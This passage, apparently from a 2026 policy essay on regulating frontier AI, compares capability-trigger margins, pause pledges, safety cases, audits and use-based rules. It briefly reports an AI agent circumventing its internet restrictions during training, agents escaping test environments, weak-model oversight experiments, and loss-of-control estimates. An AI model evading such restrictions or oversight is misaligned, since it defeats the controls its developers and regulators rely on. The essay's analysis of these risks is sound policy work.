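| As above | 4.8 |
| Capability doubles every three months | 8.0 |
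| The company tests every month | 3.4 |
| The company stops development at the test and waits for the safeguards | 1.7 |
| Tests may show only half of a model's true ability | 9.5 |
| A model may arrive five months ahead of the trend | 11.3 |

The doubling time is particularly hard to estimate. A regulator who relied on AISI's estimate of eight months for hacking would have chosen a margin of 2.2. Three months later, AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which would have required a margin of 3.8. With the smaller margin, the safeguards could have been almost four months late.

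The formula also gives only the margin between the trigger and the danger threshold. Someone still has to estimate the threshold, and if that estimate could be three times too high, the margin has to rise from 4.8 to about 14. A trigger that low might cover models already on the market, so people who want to avoid a halt have good reason to dispute it. Supporters can reply that a trigger with an imperfect margin still makes a company prepare earlier than it otherwise would, and that a regulator can correct the trigger as evidence comes in.

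### Voluntary pledges to pause

In this example, a company that stops at the trigger needs a margin of 1.7, while one that continues as it builds safeguards needs 4.8. A company that keeps a pledge to pause can therefore use a much smaller margin.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

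These exceptions apply when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to skip a precaution. A regulator should therefore not count on a voluntary pause when choosing a margin. Anthropic's reason is still understandable, because a company that stops alone may only be replaced by a less careful rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

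Companies have paused training voluntarily, but only for short periods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. Both pauses followed security incidents, so they show that a company will stop after something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a test score.

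That autumn, the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

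On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were good enough, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds with perplexity and other tests.

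NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its own progress in perplexity and said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Common standards would make rivals share that burden. But Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, the education technology writer Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, because a limit that can rise over time, with no number and nobody to enforce it, doesn't rule anything out. The published perplexity figures would at least let outsiders compare OpenAI's progress with a limit if the companies agreed on one.

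### Making the developer prove safety

Under a capability trigger, a company can continue unless a test reveals danger. Nuclear power regulators reverse this. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site has to write a safety case and satisfy the regulator before starting up a reactor. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the same rule for AI, a developer would have to wait if nobody knew whether its model was dangerous.

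A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it even if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. For example, OpenAI can't argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe by hacking once it has rated the model's hacking ability Critical. To argue that a model would not try, a developer has to know how the model will behave in untested situations.

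OpenAI accepted part of this approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes nuclear or aviation standards hard to match.

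In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese business journalist Bu Shuqing describes how the reviews would work. After the training team makes its case, another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. Senior leaders then review both, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument, but only OpenAI's own leaders hold vetoes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

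In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, who is said to have calculated the odds of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant was above 90%.

His group based its work on games in which a weaker language model tries to oversee a stronger one. When the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates, and in less than 14% of attempts at each of the other three games. These experiments could show whether one method of oversight works better than another, but they are poor evidence for an absolute probability, since nobody knows how games between today's models relate to controlling a superintelligence.

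Ordinary testing can't establish that the probability of failure is very small either. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million failure-free trials, and the trials would have to resemble the situations in which a real failure might occur. For a reactor, engineers can estimate such small probabilities by combining the measured failure rates of pumps and valves with well-understood physics.

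Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed serious fire hazards. An AI company under commercial pressure could easily make the same mistake.

A written dissent is a sensible precaution against this, especially if the critic works for someone else. Supporters also argue that a developer's failure to make a convincing case is useful information. If no company could make one, a strict rule would amount to a ban, but any company could end it by producing better evidence.

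### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

Governments could also start by collecting evidence and make stricter rules when they know more. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in bad policies, while rules made too late may leave people unprotected. They see California's SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma because it makes companies disclose evidence that public bodies can check.

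Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so pilots have a reason to report events that investigators would otherwise not hear about. An AI regulator could offer companies similar protection when they report near misses in testing, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment without doing damage.

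Audits are useful because companies don't publish much of the best evidence. METR could clearly see an acceleration at Anthropic only in unpublished data about unreleased models. Evaluators who worked inside a company, as Amodei proposes, could see such data while there was still time to act. But their value would depend on whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

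The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. If a legislature takes two years to turn an incident into a new rule, and capability doubles every four months, models will be 64 times as capable by the time the rule applies. Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 only a first step, and write that California still has to respond to the possibility of AI automating AI research.

Still, disclosure is much less burdensome than a ceiling and is useful under every other approach. A regulator can't set a trigger without test results, or judge a safety case without knowing how earlier ones failed.

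### Rules on uses, and stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort to prevent misuse outside the model. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The email provider can see that the same message went to a million people from a suspicious address, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequences of dangerous viruses, whichever model a customer used to design them.

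Governments can regulate AI in particular settings, such as hospitals or power grids, punish people who use it to do harm, and make companies pay for the damage their products cause. None of this requires knowing where the danger threshold is. Better defences also work against models that people have stolen or downloaded.

Making companies pay for damage after it happens is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe of that size.

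Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can keep up. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even if defenders could eventually protect every computer system, attackers might get capable models before the defenders had finished. Developers can reduce this risk by giving defenders a new model first, as OpenAI does with its specialised hacking model. That doesn't help against a model that escapes from its developer during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

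### Comparing the approaches

How well each approach works depends on whether danger rises sharply at a tipping point or gradually, and on whether more capable models continue to need more training compute.

| Approach | If there is a sharp tipping point | If danger rises gradually | If compute stops tracking capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on training | Protects well if it is below the tipping point | Gives up many benefits to prevent harms that milder rules could reduce | Fails, unless a research ban also works |
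| Capability triggers | Work only if tests give warning and the margin is large enough | Work well, because regulators can adjust them | Still work, but regulators need another way to choose which models to test |
| Safety cases | Protect well unless the argument overlooks the tipping point | Expensive, though regulators can ask for less when the stakes are lower | Still work, if the law covers the right developers |
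| Disclosure, audits and incident reports | May give no warning in time | Work well if governments act on what they learn | Miss some models if the law selects them by compute |
| Rules on uses, and stronger defences | Offer little protection, especially inside a laboratory | Work well for common harms | Work as before |

A government can't wait to find out which column applies, since Yudkowsky and Christiano expected much the same trends in the years before a takeoff. This favours a mixture of measures. Rules on uses and incident reports are worthwhile even if danger rises gradually, and capability triggers and safety cases add some protection against a tipping point that tests can detect. Only a ceiling protects against a tipping point with no warning signs, but it is by far the most burdensome measure.

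Governments could prepare for a ceiling without imposing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button", most of which consists of things that take years to build, such as a register of chips, checks on chip buyers, and hardware that can enforce a limit on training. The staged version of Scher and colleagues' treaty also begins with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. Preparation would cost much less than a halt and would let governments act within weeks if evidence of danger grew. But it would also create much of the surveillance that critics fear, even if governments never imposed the ceiling.
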